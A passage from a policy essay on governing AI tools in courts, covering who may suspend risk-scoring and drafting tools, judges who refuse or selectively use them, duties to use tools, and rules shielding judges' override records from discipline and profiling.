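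A court president can act within the hour if a tool starts producing absurd scores. But presidents often influence appraisals and case assignments, and in China court leaders also supervise the four types of sensitive cases. Giving a president permanent control of the software would let one person set the recommendation, see which judges depart from it and decide what happens to them. Letting the president stop the tool in an emergency, followed by a vote, keeps most of the speed without that risk.

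A judicial council is the natural body to manage a shared tool, but many councils also discipline judges. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Ramos, 2026) argues that the resolutions of Brazil's National Council of Justice are administrative in form but influence how judges reason. Judges tend to comply automatically, partly because they fear sanctions. Ramos calls the result "guided free conviction".

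His main example is a protocol on judging with a gender perspective, which began as a recommendation in 2022 and became binding in 2023. In February 2025 the Council censured a judge, partly for failing to follow the protocol, after he let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks about a victim and a defence lawyer during a jury trial. The censure was for how the judge ran the hearing, not how he decided a case, and nothing suggests that the Council has punished a judge for overriding an AI tool. But the example shows that advice can become a disciplinary duty within a few years. A council that runs court AI should leave decisions about the tools to a separate panel whose members have no part in discipline. Brazil's AI committee could serve as that panel if its members had no disciplinary role.

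Ministries are a poor choice to hold these powers because the government is a party to many cases and pays for the courts. ENCJ (2026), a report by the European network of judicial councils, argues that IT is becoming fundamental to how the judiciary works and links judicial independence to full control over that IT. In the EU, this can conflict with the AI Act, which requires a ministry that deploys a risky tool to suspend it. Legislation could avoid the conflict by making the courts the deployer. If a ministry keeps the role, it should at least suspend a tool whenever the competent judges ask. A regulator can still investigate faults, although the Act forbids it to interfere with judicial work.

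Suppliers understand their software best but have a commercial interest in keeping it running. Satterthwaite warns that courts may come to depend on a single company, and that trade secrets may prevent them from assessing errors and bias. Suppliers should therefore have duties but no vote in decisions about their tools.

### When one judge refuses to use the tool

Suppose a court assigns bail cases at random to ten judges. Nine use the risk score and detain 30% of defendants on average. The tenth refuses to look at it and detains 38%. A defendant in her courtroom can fairly ask why his liberty should depend on which judge he got.

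The gap may be due to chance. If she hears 200 cases a year and would detain 30% in the long run, her yearly rate will often be several points higher or lower. A court that checks ten judges at once should treat only rates below about 21% or above about 39% as unusual, or it will raise too many false alarms. Her 38% is within those limits. After three years and 600 cases, the limits narrow to about 25% and 35%, and 38% would count as unusual.

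Even then, her refusal may not be the cause. She may have detained 38% before the court bought the tool, in which case the tool changed her colleagues' decisions, not hers. Judges also differ without any software, and appeals are the usual remedy. So refusing a tool is not in itself unreasonable differential treatment. The court should look at whether similar defendants get different results, not at which judges use the tool.

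A stronger objection arises if the tool has made decisions more accurate, because defendants before a judge who refuses it miss a benefit that other defendants get. The court can test whether the tool helps by comparing all the judges who refuse it with all those who use it, across several courts. If it does help, publishing the results may persuade some of the refusers. If the refusers make better decisions, the court has learned something important about the tool. A legislature can also make release the default for minor charges by law, which would bind every judge whether or not she uses the score.

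A judge who uses the tool selectively is more of a problem than one who never uses it. If she can see the score before recording whether she used it, she can cite it when it supports her and ignore it when it doesn't. She should therefore have to decide whether to use the tool before it shows any output.

Refusal is fair to the parties only if they cannot pick their judge, and safe for the judge only if managers cannot reassign her cases. Both conditions depend on how the court assigns cases, which may itself involve software. Satterthwaite describes a Polish system meant to allocate cases at random. In one draw it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. The authorities had not published its source code, and a Warsaw court asked the CJEU to rule on the system in 2025. Opinion No. 26 accepts automated distribution if judges agree on the criteria and oversee the results. Authorities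 should also publish the code, because otherwise a judge who suddenly gets no bail cases cannot find out why.

Chinese policy is mixed on whether judges can refuse to use AI. Principle 5 of the 2022 Opinions lets users stop using AI assistance, but Luo reports that judges must search for similar cases before they rule. These rules are compatible only if judges may search without AI, but in Luo's account an algorithm selects the cases.

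### When everyone must stop, or everyone must use it

Suspending a tool for the whole court system affects judges who were satisfied with it. If the compensation software underpays women and a judicial council switches it off, every judge loses a source of information, but nobody tells them what to award. This is a much weaker influence than the binding legal position in *Hann-Invest*.

Suspending a tool can change a judge's decisions, as Kentucky's experience with release recommendations suggests, but so can leaving a faulty tool in place. The council should therefore follow criteria that it published in advance, apply them to every court whose tool has the same fault, and let people challenge the result.

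The power to suspend a tool becomes dangerous when someone uses it to target a particular case. Suppose a court president suspends a sentencing tool a week before a senior official's bribery trial because its recommended range is higher than he would like. He has removed a figure that the judge or prosecutor might have relied on, even though he has given the judge no instruction. A suspension should therefore never single out a pending case. If the tool is unsuitable for one defendant, the judge hearing the case can exclude it.

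Some judges will have seen the tool's output before the suspension but not yet decided the case. They cannot forget the output, so the best they can do is tell both parties about the fault, hear their responses and explain the decision without relying on the output.

A duty to use a tool can mean three things, the mildest of which is a duty to look at its output, much like a duty to read a probation report. This leaves the decision to the judge, provided the parties see the same output and the duty ends when the tool is suspended. A judge with a specific reason to distrust the output should still be able to exclude it.

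The effect of a duty to explain departures from a tool's output depends on who receives the explanation. Parties who receive it in the judgment can appeal, but requiring the judge to give it to court leaders before she can issue the judgment comes close to the arrangement the CJEU rejected. Satterthwaite also reports UNESCO's warning that judges may start to justify not following the system instead of explaining their decision. An override form that requires reasons whether the judge follows or overrides the tool reduces this risk, and the judgment itself should start from the facts and the law.

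The strictest rule requires judges to follow the tool's output, which is incompatible with judicial independence. Legislatures also bind judges, for example with minimum sentences. But they do so through published laws that parties can read and challenge, while a supplier can change a model's output over a weekend.

Workload targets can oblige judges to use a tool even when no rule requires it. Suppose a court expects 60 decisions a month because that is what judges manage with a drafting assistant. If each case takes 20% longer without it, a judge who refuses the assistant completes 50 and misses the target every month. Satterthwaite lists efficiency targets among the risks to independence. A court should set targets that judges can meet without the tool. If existing targets were based on using it, the court should lower them for everyone while the tool is suspended.

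### Rules that protect judges

As in the earlier specimen clauses, the numbers are illustrations.

1. Override forms, deviation alerts and usage logs may not affect a judge's appraisal, promotion, pay, discipline or case assignments. The same applies to any statistic based on them.
2. Only the judge hearing the case receives a deviation alert. It may not delay her judgment.
3. Auditors receive a code in place of each judge's name. Somebody outside court management holds the key. The operator publishes figures only for groups of at least ten judges.
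4. The operator logs every access to a record that names a judge, and she can see the log.
5. Whoever suspends, restarts or changes a tool, or refuses a request to do so, publishes the reasons within five working days.
6. Any judge or party affected may challenge the decision before judges who took no part in it. They rule within 20 working days, and a suspended tool stays off until then.
7. No decision about a tool may single out a judge or a pending case, except that a judge may exclude the tool from a case she is hearing.

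Rule 3 requires more than deleting names, because judgments usually name the judge and anyone with a case number can look her up. In a small court, a hearing date may be enough to identify her. The operator should link each case to later events itself and then replace case numbers with codes. It can replace exact dates with the month of the hearing and the number of days until a missed hearing or arrest. The minimum of ten judges exists because an average for a court with three judges reveals a great deal about each of them.

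Outsiders can also profile judges. Some litigants use specialised AI to predict how a particular judge will rule, then choose their court based on the prediction. Satterthwaite notes that in 2019 France became the first country to outlaw such analytics. A court that collects override forms would create much better data for such predictions, so it should keep the forms out of public databases and away from the supplier.

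Under the first rule, some judges who deserve a sanction will escape it. In the earlier example of a 15-point gap in detention rates, 8 points came from how judges responded to the tool. Under these rules, the court would know that its judges treat two groups differently but could not use the forms to discipline the worst of them. Disciplinary bodies can still rely on judgments, hearing records and complaints, but a bias spread over hundreds of short bail decisions may not be visible in any single one. The person who holds the key can send each judge her own figures in confidence, and the court can discuss the pooled results with all its judges.

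Many people will find this too lenient, but judges who feared the forms would probably stop filling them in honestly. A narrow exception makes sense for bribery, where an investigator who already has evidence from another source could ask a judge from another court for permission to see the records of the suspect's cases.

The supplier's contract has to support these rules, since it is hard to add terms once the court depends on the software. Satterthwaite advises states to keep ownership of their data and to avoid agreements that cut off their access to it if they stop paying. The contract should also require the supplier to stop the tool within an hour of a valid request, and to show its formula or model to the court's auditors under a duty of confidentiality. The supplier must not keep judges' identities, use override records to train other products, or claim a penalty when the court suspends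 the tool.

If a court pays its AI supplier a fee for each recommendation judges accept, the supplier has a reason to make overriding slow and awkward. A fixed fee removes that incentive.

The court can test the access rules during its yearly drills by having someone from the president's office ask the operator for one judge's override rate, with a plausible excuse such as planning her training. The operator should refuse, and the request should appear in the log that the judge can read.
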